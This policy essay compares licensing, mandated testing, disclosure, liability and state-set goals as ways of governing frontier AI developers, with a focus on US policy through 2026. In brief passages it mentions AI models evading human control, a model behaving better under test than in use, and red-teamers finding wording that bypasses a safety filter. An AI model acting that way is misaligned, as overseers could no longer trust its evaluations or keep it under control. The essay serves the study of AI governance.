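# How governments steer frontier AI developers: licensing, mandated testing and state-set goals compared across economies

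## What licensing, mandated testing and state-set goals are

Governments can influence the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in several ways. They can license an activity, which means forbidding it until they give permission. They can require companies to test their systems, or set goals for the industry and pay firms to pursue them. Milder options include requiring companies to publish their safety plans and leaving courts to award damages after an accident. The United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan each combine these measures differently.

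Frontier developers are firms that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A model is the trained software, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training adjusts until the software produces useful text, code or images. The list of frontier developers changes as the technology advances. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It also named Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, as frontier developers.

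### Why governments act before harm occurs

Much of the law assigns blame only after an injury. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why this approach works badly for frontier models. A model may have a dangerous ability that its developer neither intended nor noticed. Once the public can use the model, nobody can reliably prevent every misuse. And if a thief copies the weights or the developer publishes them, the model can spread and nobody can recall it.

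The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, therefore defined frontier models by what they might be able to do. A rule that waited for proof of a dangerous ability would often start too late. The definition covers highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The group's examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

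A government that acts early has to act with limited knowledge. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem using the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, change has become expensive. Licensing, mandated testing and state-set goals differ in how much a government has to know before it can use them.

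### The instruments

Under licensing, the law forbids an activity, such as training, releasing or exporting a model, until an authority permits it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from registration, in which a firm only tells the government what it is doing. A licence involves review and deliberation before the activity starts. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits, so its register works as a licence. China's "filing" procedure may also work as a licence, because it assesses public generative AI services and enters them in an official register before launch.

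Licences also vary in how much the rules spell out. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States knows in advance which studies and inspections it faces, while officials review export licence applications case by case, with far more discretion. De facto licensing is further still from a written rule, as firms wait for official approval even though no statute requires it. Critics apply the term to American practice since June 2026.

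Mandated testing is a legal duty to evaluate a model, or to let an authority or a third party evaluate it. Evaluators might have the model try to break into a practice computer, or have specialists try to provoke harmful answers, which the industry calls red teaming. A duty to test does not always come with a government power to block the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but gave officials no power to approve or reject the models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reserve the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which the regulator requires tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Their template is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold.

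Testing by agreement is government evaluation that the developer may refuse. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, but not to obtain approval. Disclosure has become the approach lawmakers most often agree on. CSIS's 2026 comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework*, examined nine frameworks, including six US state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found that all nine include publishing a safety plan.

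Liability is the duty to pay for harm that has already happened. Under negligence rules a firm pays if it took too little care, and under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The prospect of paying should make firms more careful. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, calls liability the default American instrument for frontier AI. Ball doubts that it suits misuse by customers, since the victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and adds that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the injured. A catastrophe could also cost more than any firm owns.

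A state-set goal is an objective for AI development that a government chooses and pursues through plans, funding, procurement or ownership. It falls under what Carvão and colleagues call enabling policies, as opposed to restricting ones. They note that public funding and purchasing have often shaped a technology long before it was profitable. The goal can be safety, speed, national self-sufficiency or wide adoption, and the form of the instrument does not determine which.

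### Four questions that tell them apart

The descriptions below cover who decides whether the model goes ahead, at what stage they decide (training, internal use, release or export), what happens if one side refuses, and who has to prove what. They present each instrument in its plain form, but actual laws often combine several.

| Instrument | Who decides | Stage | What follows a refusal | Burden of proof |
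|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The authority | Whichever stage the statute names | The activity stays illegal | The developer must show that it meets the standard |
| De facto licensing | In law the developer, in practice officials | Usually release or export | Delay, or fear of official retaliation | The developer, often without a written standard |
| Mandated testing | The developer, after the tests | Usually before release, sometimes repeatedly | A fine or an order for skipping a test | The developer documents its tests; the authority proves a breach |
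| Testing by agreement | The developer | Usually before release | No legal penalty | Neither side |
| Disclosure duty | The developer | Any stage, including after release | A penalty for silence or false statements | The authority must prove the omission |
| Liability | The developer first, a court later | After harm | Damages, if a firm that refused precautions loses in court | The injured party, in most claims |
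| State-set goal | The state picks the aim; a private firm usually chooses whether to join | Often before training | Loss of money, contracts or favour | The developer must show that it serves the aim |

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, has trained a model with 100 billion parameters. Its engineers find that the model can break into common server software about as well as a skilled professional. They add a filter that blocks most requests to do this, and Tarn wants to start selling the model in March.

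If a release licence is required, Tarn must send its results to the authority and wait for a decision. Tarn has to satisfy officials that the filter will hold, and they can withhold approval without proving that it will fail. March may pass before they decide, but Tarn's own engineers can use the model at work in the meantime. Tarn would have needed a training licence perhaps a year earlier, before there was a model to examine, so officials could have judged only Tarn's security, record and plans. An export licence requirement might prevent Tarn from selling abroad while still allowing sales at home.

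If a law only requires testing, Tarn can sell in March whatever the tests reveal, as long as it ran them properly. Some laws also require developers to reduce the risks that the tests reveal, which could delay Tarn. Under testing by agreement, a government laboratory asks for two weeks with the model, and Tarn consents because the laboratory knows attack methods that Tarn does not. The laboratory finds a wording that gets past the filter, but Tarn alone decides whether to fix the filter before March. However, if Tarn suspects that it would lose public contracts by refusing, the agreement has begun to work as a de facto licence, even though its terms have not changed.

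If the law requires only disclosure, Tarn publishes its safety plan and sells on time, and any pressure comes from customers, insurers, journalists and legislators who read the plan. If the law imposes only liability, no outsider has a say in March. In September a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. The hospital must show that Tarn took too little care and could have foreseen the attack, and Tarn will argue that the criminal caused the damage.

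A state-set goal would have affected Tarn much earlier. Suppose a ministry wants software that finds flaws in the electricity grid, and offers chips and a purchase contract to firms that will build it. Tarn might then have trained a different model from the start. If it declined the offer, it could still sell in March, but with less money and perhaps against a rival that accepted.

### Compute thresholds

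Few governments want to put every small software firm through all this, so many laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The unit is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, and the threshold counts the total over the whole of training, whatever the speed of the machines. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

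A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If Tarn's model, with its 100 billion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, the sum runs:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

Reaching 10²⁶ takes ten times as much. Tarn could feed the same model 167 trillion tokens, or train one of 316 billion parameters on 53 trillion. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

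That factor of ten affects which laws cover Tarn's model. According to CSIS, the EU's AI Act imposes basic duties at 10²³ operations and heavier ones, including evaluation, at 10²⁵, so the model falls just inside the heavier tier. The California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ operations and also use a revenue threshold of at least $500 million a year. Neither would cover this model, whatever Tarn's revenue.

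In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, working from outside estimates, listed three models above 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed the White House that spring with its skill at finding software flaws, was not among the three, perhaps only because outsiders lacked the figures.

Compute is useful to regulators because a firm can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as a first marker, to be refined later. It has since become less reliable for some models. Ball points out that "reasoning" models gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run, and that many of the older thresholds would have missed them. Guha and colleagues made a related point in 2023, when small models had begun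 to match larger ones.

The EU lets its AI Office designate a model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach the duties to large developers rather than particular models. Regulators would then not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, but they could miss a small firm with a dangerous system.

### The early case for licensing

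Licensing reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as Cheddar reported in *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress, calls for new agency*. He also wanted tests before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Senators followed with two plans, neither of which Congress enacted. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined an oversight body that would license certain models, while Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to license the dominant companies.

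Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller argument for licensing that July. They argued that a licence can prevent a dangerous act, whereas fines punish a breach only after it has happened. They compared a licence for release to the approval of medicines. They thought developers might also need a licence for development, because thieves can take a model before release and some developers may never release their models. They cited two precedents for requiring permission at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and an American programme registers and inspects those who hold dangerous pathogens.

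They also thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might overburden developers of 2023's models. Evidence of potential harm has since grown. CSIS reports that Mythos could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. Whether other approaches are inadequate is still in dispute.

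Carpenter and Ezell explained why a veto makes testing work better. A regulator usually demands more proof than the firm would ask of itself, so the firm runs more tests. A company with other products in development also has reason to behave well, because the same officials will judge those products. This pressure weakens once a medicine is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

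Medicines, though, suit the method unusually well. A molecule stays the same after approval, doctors know most of the ways a drug can injure, and a secret clinical trial is hard to run. Frontier models meet these conditions poorly. Users can modify them after approval, nobody can put firm probabilities on the worst outcomes, and a model may behave better under test than in use. In the method's favour, training costs so much that few firms can afford it, and it needs data centres that outsiders can observe. Carpenter and Ezell insisted that their argument was not "an impossibility result". *Certified Safe* (2024), a report of the same year, went further and urged serious consideration of approval regulation, but said it could not be effective without three urgent pieces of preparatory work.

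### Objections and replies

One objection to licensing is that too little is known technically to set the standard an applicant would have to meet. Car makers crash their cars in ways that imitate common accidents. Guha and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for a model with no particular task, and how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again. Reviews could also take too long. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says a developer earns the most from a model in the few months after release, so a review of that length could outlast the period in which the model pays for itself.

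Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, but argue that regulators can still judge whether a company's own practices are adequate. They would have regulators start with broad principles, supervise closely, hire experts quickly and write firmer rules as knowledge grows. Guha and colleagues suggest trial schemes, or "sandboxes", in which firms and officials study new systems together before any licensing begins. Hiring experts may be easier than critics fear. Ball, who expects Congress to underfund any AI regulator, concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts recruited able staff.

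Broad principles, however, leave more to the judgement of officials. The objection to this discretion is that an official who can delay a valuable product without giving a reason can also favour a friend or punish a critic. Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the American administration did not know what a company had to do to win approval, and the libertarian Cato Institute made the same charge a month later. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

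That remedy addresses much of the complaint, which applies most strongly to licensing without published criteria. It does not address all of it, because Congress would need the technical standards that Guha and colleagues found missing. A legislature can still set deadlines, require written reasons and allow appeals while the science is unsettled.

Nearly everyone in the debate worries about capture, the bending of regulation to private interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulated firms tend to win contests over regulation because they have more at stake than scattered consumers do. Licensing also favours large firms because they can absorb its costs. For comparison, Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new medicine to market. Anderljung and colleagues would subsidise smaller developers, and a high threshold for requiring a licence would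 exempt most of them.

Ball worries more about outsiders. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits on it. He prefers several private certifiers supervised by the government, with protection from some lawsuits for developers who join. But firms could then choose the most lenient certifier, and Ball's own scheme has to include safeguards against this. A statute that let the regulator refuse a license only for a short list of grave dangers would also give other industries less to lobby for.

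Some critics doubt the whole approach. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that governments learn more from collaborative testing than from penalties. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks that states can regulate domestic uses of AI, but that the usual methods are less effective against development at a global frontier. A national licence has no effect on a model trained elsewhere unless the government can also control access to its market or to the necessary chips. Bullock (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build up the ability to impose them later. This approach resolves the Collingridge dilemma only if governments can then act quickly.

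Most of these authors have American agencies in mind, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals applied most directly to the United States. Participants in the debate assume a government that is separate from the firms and restrains them. A government that also finances or owns its developers can steer them without refusing anyone a licence. This is one reason to expect a country's economic institutions to influence its choice of instrument.

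## Why economic institutions might shape the choice of instrument

Varieties of capitalism, a theory dating from 2001, is one of the best known in comparative political economy, which studies why market economies work differently. It sorts rich countries by how their firms deal with workers, investors and each other. Its founders wrote about wages, training and finance, and did not set out to predict how governments would treat a dangerous technology. Using the theory for that purpose requires several additional steps, some weaker than others.

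### How firms solve coordination problems

Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, start with the firm rather than the state. A firm has to negotiate wages with its workforce, find people with the right skills, persuade investors to trust it, work with suppliers and customers, and get its employees to share what they know. In all five areas, both sides can gain from cooperating, but each has reason to fear the other will take advantage.

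A company that pays to train an apprentice machinist, for example, may lose her to a competitor that trains nobody. In Germany, employers' associations and trade unions reduce this risk. They agree on what apprentices in each trade should learn, press large firms to take them on, and set similar wages across an industry, which makes poaching harder. Few American associations are strong enough to do this, so workers tend to learn general skills in school or college and carry them from job to job.

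The United States is the theory's main example of a liberal market economy, in which firms coordinate mainly through markets, contracts and courts. Germany is a coordinated market economy, where firms rely more on associations, standards bodies and long-term ties. Every capitalist country has some of both kinds of coordination. Among the larger members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Hall and Soskice counted six liberal economies, including Britain, and ten coordinated ones, including Japan. They described six others, including France, as being in "more ambiguous positions".

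The theory also explains why a country's institutions tend to match. Two institutions are complementary if having one increases the returns from the other. For example, a stock market may bring higher returns where the law requires companies to disclose more, and firms can offer secure jobs more easily where investors do not insist on steady profits. Firms build their strategies around such combinations. Hall and Soskice therefore expect a government to support new international rules only if those rules do not undermine the institutions that give its firms an advantage. They add that governments may misjudge this and also have other concerns.

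They supported the theory with European patent data from 1983–84 and 1993–94. American firms specialised in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, where progress tends to come in leaps, while German firms specialised in fields such as machine tools, where it comes in small improvements. But two countries are a small sample, and *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* (Bartha, 2024) describes the later results on innovation as controversial.

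### Adding the state

Hall and Soskice gave governments a fairly small role, arguing that a state usually knows too little about firms to tell them what to do and that its main task is to help them cooperate. Schmidt (2007), in *Bringing the State Back Into the Varieties of Capitalism*, objects that this neglect of state action is one reason the theory cannot account for all kinds of capitalism. Schmidt adds a third kind to their two, the state-influenced market economy, of which France is a standard example. François and Lemercier (2014), in *State or Status Capitalism?*, quote Schmidt's earlier description of a French state that tried to direct the economy through planning, industrial policy and state-owned firms.

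Scholars have proposed a "state-permeated" type of capitalism to describe China. The political scientist Andreas Nölke explains it in Developing Economics' *When does state-permeated capitalism work?* (2020), which draws on a study of Brazil, India, China and South Africa between 2000 and 2015. China and India came closest to the type. Local governments there form alliances with the large companies in their regions, and these alliances compete, which stops any single group from taking over the state's economic policy. The national government also controls entry to a huge market, and China used that control to make Western car makers form joint ventures with local firms and hand over technology.

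Both types belong to a broader class, the state-led economy, in which the state directs investment and firms through plans, finance and ownership. China fits this description well, but scholars disagree about present-day France. Schmidt (2005), in *L'État, l'économie et la protection sociale aux États-Unis et en Europe*, found that all the states compared had moved away from direct intervention, to different degrees. Ornston and Vail (2016), in *The Developmental State in Developed Societies*, call France a "marketizing state", one that uses both coercion and compensation to increase competition. Bartha cites a 2016 statistical analysis of EU members, which then included Britain, that groups France with Germany and Britain.

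In 2022, according to Bartha, Soskice himself moved the United States out of the liberal group and into a category of its own, because no other country plays the same part in disruptive innovation. Frontier AI is that kind of innovation. If Soskice is right, American AI policy may be a poor guide to what liberal economies will do.

Of the thirteen current EU members that Hall and Soskice classified, seven are coordinated, five are ambiguous and one, Ireland, is liberal. Treating the EU as mainly coordinated is reasonable, but it is a judgement. South Korea is not on their list, though they mention it alongside Japan as a country where groups of companies do much of the coordinating.

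### From type of economy to instrument

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer whose model can break into servers, has one competitor, and each must decide whether to spend three months on safety tests. If both test, each earns a profit of 6. If neither does, an accident damages trust in the whole industry and each earns 4. If only one tests, it earns 2, and the other earns 8 because it reaches customers first. Whatever its competitor does, each firm earns 2 more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and earn 4 instead of 6. A government can change the result by making each firm expect to lose more than 2 if it skips the tests.

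Several institutions could impose that loss, and the type of economy affects which of them a government can use most easily. Hall and Soskice, drawing on work by Stewart Wood, argue that economic policies succeed when they fit the way firms already coordinate. Tailoring a policy to firms' needs requires detailed information from them, which they hesitate to give to a government that might later use it against them. In coordinated economies, firms trust their own associations to collect the information and supervise the policy. Liberal economies mostly lack such associations, so their governments do better with incentives that work through markets. The published theory's examples are training schemes, regional development and research subsidies, so applying it to AI safety is an inference.

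In a liberal economy, customers, insurers and courts can impose the loss, and disclosure duties and liability help them do so. Testing by agreement also suits such an economy because it resembles a contract. A liberal government should therefore prefer these three instruments to licensing. Hall and Soskice's stock-market example comes close to an argument for disclosure, but they do not discuss which safety instrument a government would choose.

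American medicine is a reason to treat this prediction with caution. The patent data show that biotechnology and medical engineering are among the country's strengths, even though many products in both fields need FDA approval. A liberal economy can apparently license an industry and still lead the world in it. The prediction describes a tendency, which fear of mass casualties could override.

In a coordinated economy, an industry association could find out that Tarn's competitor had skipped its tests and shut the competitor out of joint projects. The government can write a broad duty, let firms and standards bodies negotiate the details, and require an assessment against what they agree. The published theory covers much of this. German associations set technical standards, and German courts accept unusually open-ended contracts between firms if the contracts rest on the association's standards.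 But the theory does not establish that the assessment would be compulsory. An association that disciplines its members well may make a law unnecessary, leaving a coordinated economy with voluntary codes. A law becomes more useful when the leading developers are foreign and can ignore the association.

The prediction is also weaker for Japan and South Korea than for Germany. Japanese firms cooperate mainly within *keiretsu*, groups of companies from different industries, while firms in the same industry compete sharply. Hall and Soskice report that attempts by Japan's industry ministry to organise joint research within industries had very limited success. Rival AI developers might find it just as hard to agree on common tests.

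A government in a state-led economy can impose the loss itself by withdrawing credit, contracts or permission to operate. It should therefore prefer licensing and state-set goals, which rely on these powers. The published link between this type of economy and AI rules comes from Tonev (2024), who compared American federal policy with Chinese central policy in *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation*. Tonev found that China had adopted more binding rules, while the United States relied more on markets, ethical guidance and company promises. Tonev observes that this difference corresponds to liberal capitalism in the United States and state-permeated capitalism in China. But the countries also differ in their political systems and treatment of speech, so this comparison cannot show that their economies caused the difference. It is also an inference that a government with more binding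 rules would prefer licensing and state-set goals.

Even where the state owns AI developers, a national government may want a licensing system as a check on cities that have invested in a developer and so have a reason to go easy on it.

### State control and private power

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (May 2026) classifies governments by their AI policy alone, leaving aside how the rest of the economy works. It was published by CERRE, a European research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. The paper uses two scales, which together give four positions. The first is state control, which requires both the will and the ability to control AI. The second is private power, which ranges from an industry where no firm has much influence to one where a few firms have a great deal.

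| State control | Private power | How AI develops | Who is there, according to CERRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Dispersed, or in the service of the state | Firms carry out the state's aims | China, with US federal policy moving towards it |
| Strong | Concentrated | Regulators and large firms balance each other | The EU under its AI Act, though its competition law aims to disperse private power |
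| Weak | Concentrated | A few firms set the course | The present situation, as many governments see it; Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore seek slightly more control |
| Weak | Dispersed | Many firms compete, with unpredictable results | Nobody yet; CERRE recommends that the EU move this way, with moderate state control |

The scheme usefully distinguishes a regulator that confronts independent firms, as in the EU, from a state whose firms work on its behalf, as in China. Mandated testing makes most sense in the first case and state-set goals in the second. But a state with strong control could still license, test or buy, so its strength alone doesn't show which instrument it will choose. The two scales also overlap, because China's place on one depends on its place on the other. CERRE counts private power in China as dispersed, despite the country's very large AI firms, because those firms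 answer to the state.

The United States is the hardest case for the 2001 theory. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan covering energy, data centres, chips and models, with the stated aim of winning a race against other countries. CERRE reads this as a move towards the Chinese approach, in which the state and private firms work closely together. Yet American stock markets, labour markets and contract law had hardly changed. CERRE also considers whether the large AI firms had captured the policy, but doubts it because the plan barely mentions them. That is weak evidence, because an influential firm has little need to be named in a plan. If the firms did shape the plan, the United States may have moved less far from the liberal type than its position in the scheme implies.

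### Champions and outsiders

Governments do not treat all firms in a country alike. A domestic champion is a home firm that its government treats as strategically important and protects or promotes. Since governments seldom publish a list, observers have to look for outward signs:

- state funding, such as grants, cheap loans, subsidised computing or a public shareholding
- procurement, especially large or long contracts with ministries and the armed forces
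- diplomatic defence, for example when ministers protest against foreign rules or sanctions that hurt the firm
- a role in drafting the rules that the firm will have to obey.

A single sign that a firm is a national champion can mislead. Governments also buy software from foreign companies. CERRE notes that EU officials worked out their code for general-purpose models with a small group of mostly American developers. Taking part in the drafting did not make those developers European champions. A firm may also win contracts from one ministry while it is in dispute with another. The signs must also come before the treatment they are supposed to explain. Otherwise the argument is circular, because lenient treatment is used as evidence that a firm is a champion and then explained by that status.

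Two opposed predictions, both inferences, follow for a firm without this status. One is that officials may regulate it harder, because they lose little by delaying it and it has had few chances to influence the rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who analyse AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, say that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in pushing EU regulators towards its private goals. A competitor without a government behind it would have to accept the result. Foreign firms might fare worst, since restricting them puts few domestic jobs at risk.

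An outsider may instead escape control, because a state that steers with money has little hold over a firm that takes none. Officials may also overlook the firm until it succeeds. Champions, by contrast, attract control because they are important. CERRE links the close surveillance of Chinese AI firms to the strategic importance that Beijing attaches to the technology. Foreign firms can also leave. Lancieri and colleagues recall that Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, although this meant giving up the market.

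Both predictions could hold for the same firm under different instruments, since it might wait longest for a licence but still choose its own research goals. A firm's status should also matter less where courts can overturn unequal treatment than where officials decide case by case. In China, a firm that the central government ignores may still have a provincial patron, given the local alliances that Nölke describes in Developing Economics.

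### Rival explanations

Whether a country is home to a frontier developer may affect its choice of instrument more than its type of economy does. CERRE groups Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore as "middle powers" whose firms are not global leaders in AI. Strict rules would burden their small domestic developers but remain largely unable to reach the leading foreign ones, so all four favour guidelines and dialogue. Under the 2001 theory, liberal Britain and Canada would instead be expected to choose different instruments from coordinated Japan. The EU fits neither explanation perfectly. It also depends mostly on foreign developers, yet CERRE calls its AI Act the furthest-reaching AI law in the world. The size of its market may be the reason, as a developer would lose far more customers by leaving the EU than by leaving Singapore.

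Great-power rivalry could push governments in the same direction whatever their economies look like. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a regulatory race in which each country fears that another will gain a decisive lead. Each then drops safety rules that might slow its own developers, and all of them become less safe. The countries are in the same position as Tarn and its competitor, except that no court or association can punish the one that skips the tests.

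Abiri calls the belief behind this race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that safety rules slow innovation considerably, and that racing ahead without them makes the country more secure. Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for instance, shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, which makes a lasting lead look doubtful. A defender of the race could reply that even a short lead would be valuable if the leader used it to speed up its own research. The evidence that good rules help innovation is less direct, because much of it concerns environmental regulation.

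Even if Abiri is right on every point, rivalry can still explain what governments do if ministers believe the assumptions. Rivalry may also increase state direction while weakening safety rules. The American Action Plan, for example, played down safety while expanding the government's ambitions. If rivalry is the main cause, the United States and China should both set more goals for their developers and guard their technology more closely, but be reluctant to delay releases at home.

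The party in office can explain policy changes that happen too quickly for economic institutions to have caused them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order put safety first, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But party does not explain every decision. In the summer of 2025, the Republican-majority Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, although the administration wanted to override such laws.

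Finally, officials may reuse the kinds of regulation they know. CERRE notes that the EU modelled its AI Act on its framework for product rules, and that China built its AI regulations on earlier laws about cybersecurity and privacy. The influence of administrative tradition is hard to separate from that of economic type. As Hall and Soskice observe, many liberal economies have British-style governments, which concentrate power in the executive, while coordinated economies tend to have coalitions or other arrangements that share power.

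Their account of Britain also gives a reason to doubt the prediction for liberal economies. Business groups there were reluctant to strike bargains with a government that had the power to break them. Testing by agreement is such a bargain, because the developer lets officials examine one of its most valuable secrets and trusts them not to use what they learn against it. On this argument, such testing should be harder to arrange in Britain than its liberal economy would suggest.

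## United States federal government: voluntary testing before release

On paper, American federal policy is close to what the theory predicts for a liberal market economy. Frontier developers may let the government examine their models before release, but no federal law requires it. In practice, the White House has gained considerable influence over releases since June 2026. It also sets goals for the industry more openly than the theory suggests.

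### From a reporting duty to a request

In 2023, the Biden White House persuaded leading developers to commit voluntarily to safety and security tests before release, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. That October, Biden made part of this mandatory through Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private firms only where a statute already gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence.

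The duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's Commerce Department had also announced voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and the new administration renegotiated these instead of cancelling them.

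For more than a year the Trump administration mostly removed rules. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos then prompted it to draft an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly because of objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

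The signed version changed little else, apart from adding the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, where the draft had named only the head of the department's standards agency. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document. The shorter review is consistent with the idea that great-power rivalry makes governments reluctant to delay releases at home, but ordinary lobbying would explain it equally well.

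### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's framework for new models addresses one danger, cyber-attacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, to measure a model's capability in cyber operations. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

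Biden's order covered models based on how much computation was used to train them. Trump's uses hacking ability instead, so a fairly small model that hacks well can qualify. But the test is secret, so a developer has to ask for its model's score. The definition also excludes models that could help a novice make a biological weapon but are poor at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in federal policy from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security.

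A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for its trade secrets and against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

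The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, wants to release its model to the public on 31 March, after giving hospitals and banks four weeks with it. The partners must have the model by 3 March, so a full review would start on 1 February. Under the May draft, it would have started on 3 December. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

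Tarn may decline all of this. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's note, says that the order gives the government no veto and lets the developer decide when to launch a model publicly. Refusing also carries no penalty. However, Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may be less competitive for government contracts, get later access to federal cybersecurity resources, or lose the chance to become a trusted partner for other firms' models. A developer with no government business could ignore most of these drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system may miss dangerous models if a major developer stays out. It adds that the review may be too short to find every risk, and that federal files containing model details would attract thieves.

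Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump may have given up little by including this clause. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that he could not have created such a requirement without relying on a statute, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt.

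The clause also protects developers less than it seems to. Another provision preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the export controls that officials used against Anthropic that same month. Under a third, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that believed officials were running an unofficial licensing system, as the Center for American Progress says they are, could not sue based on the clause alone.

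### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Most of the government's published testing agreements are with a small office that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the additional task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

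On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. Meta was notably absent. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House pressed Meta to join and that the company hoped to sign soon.

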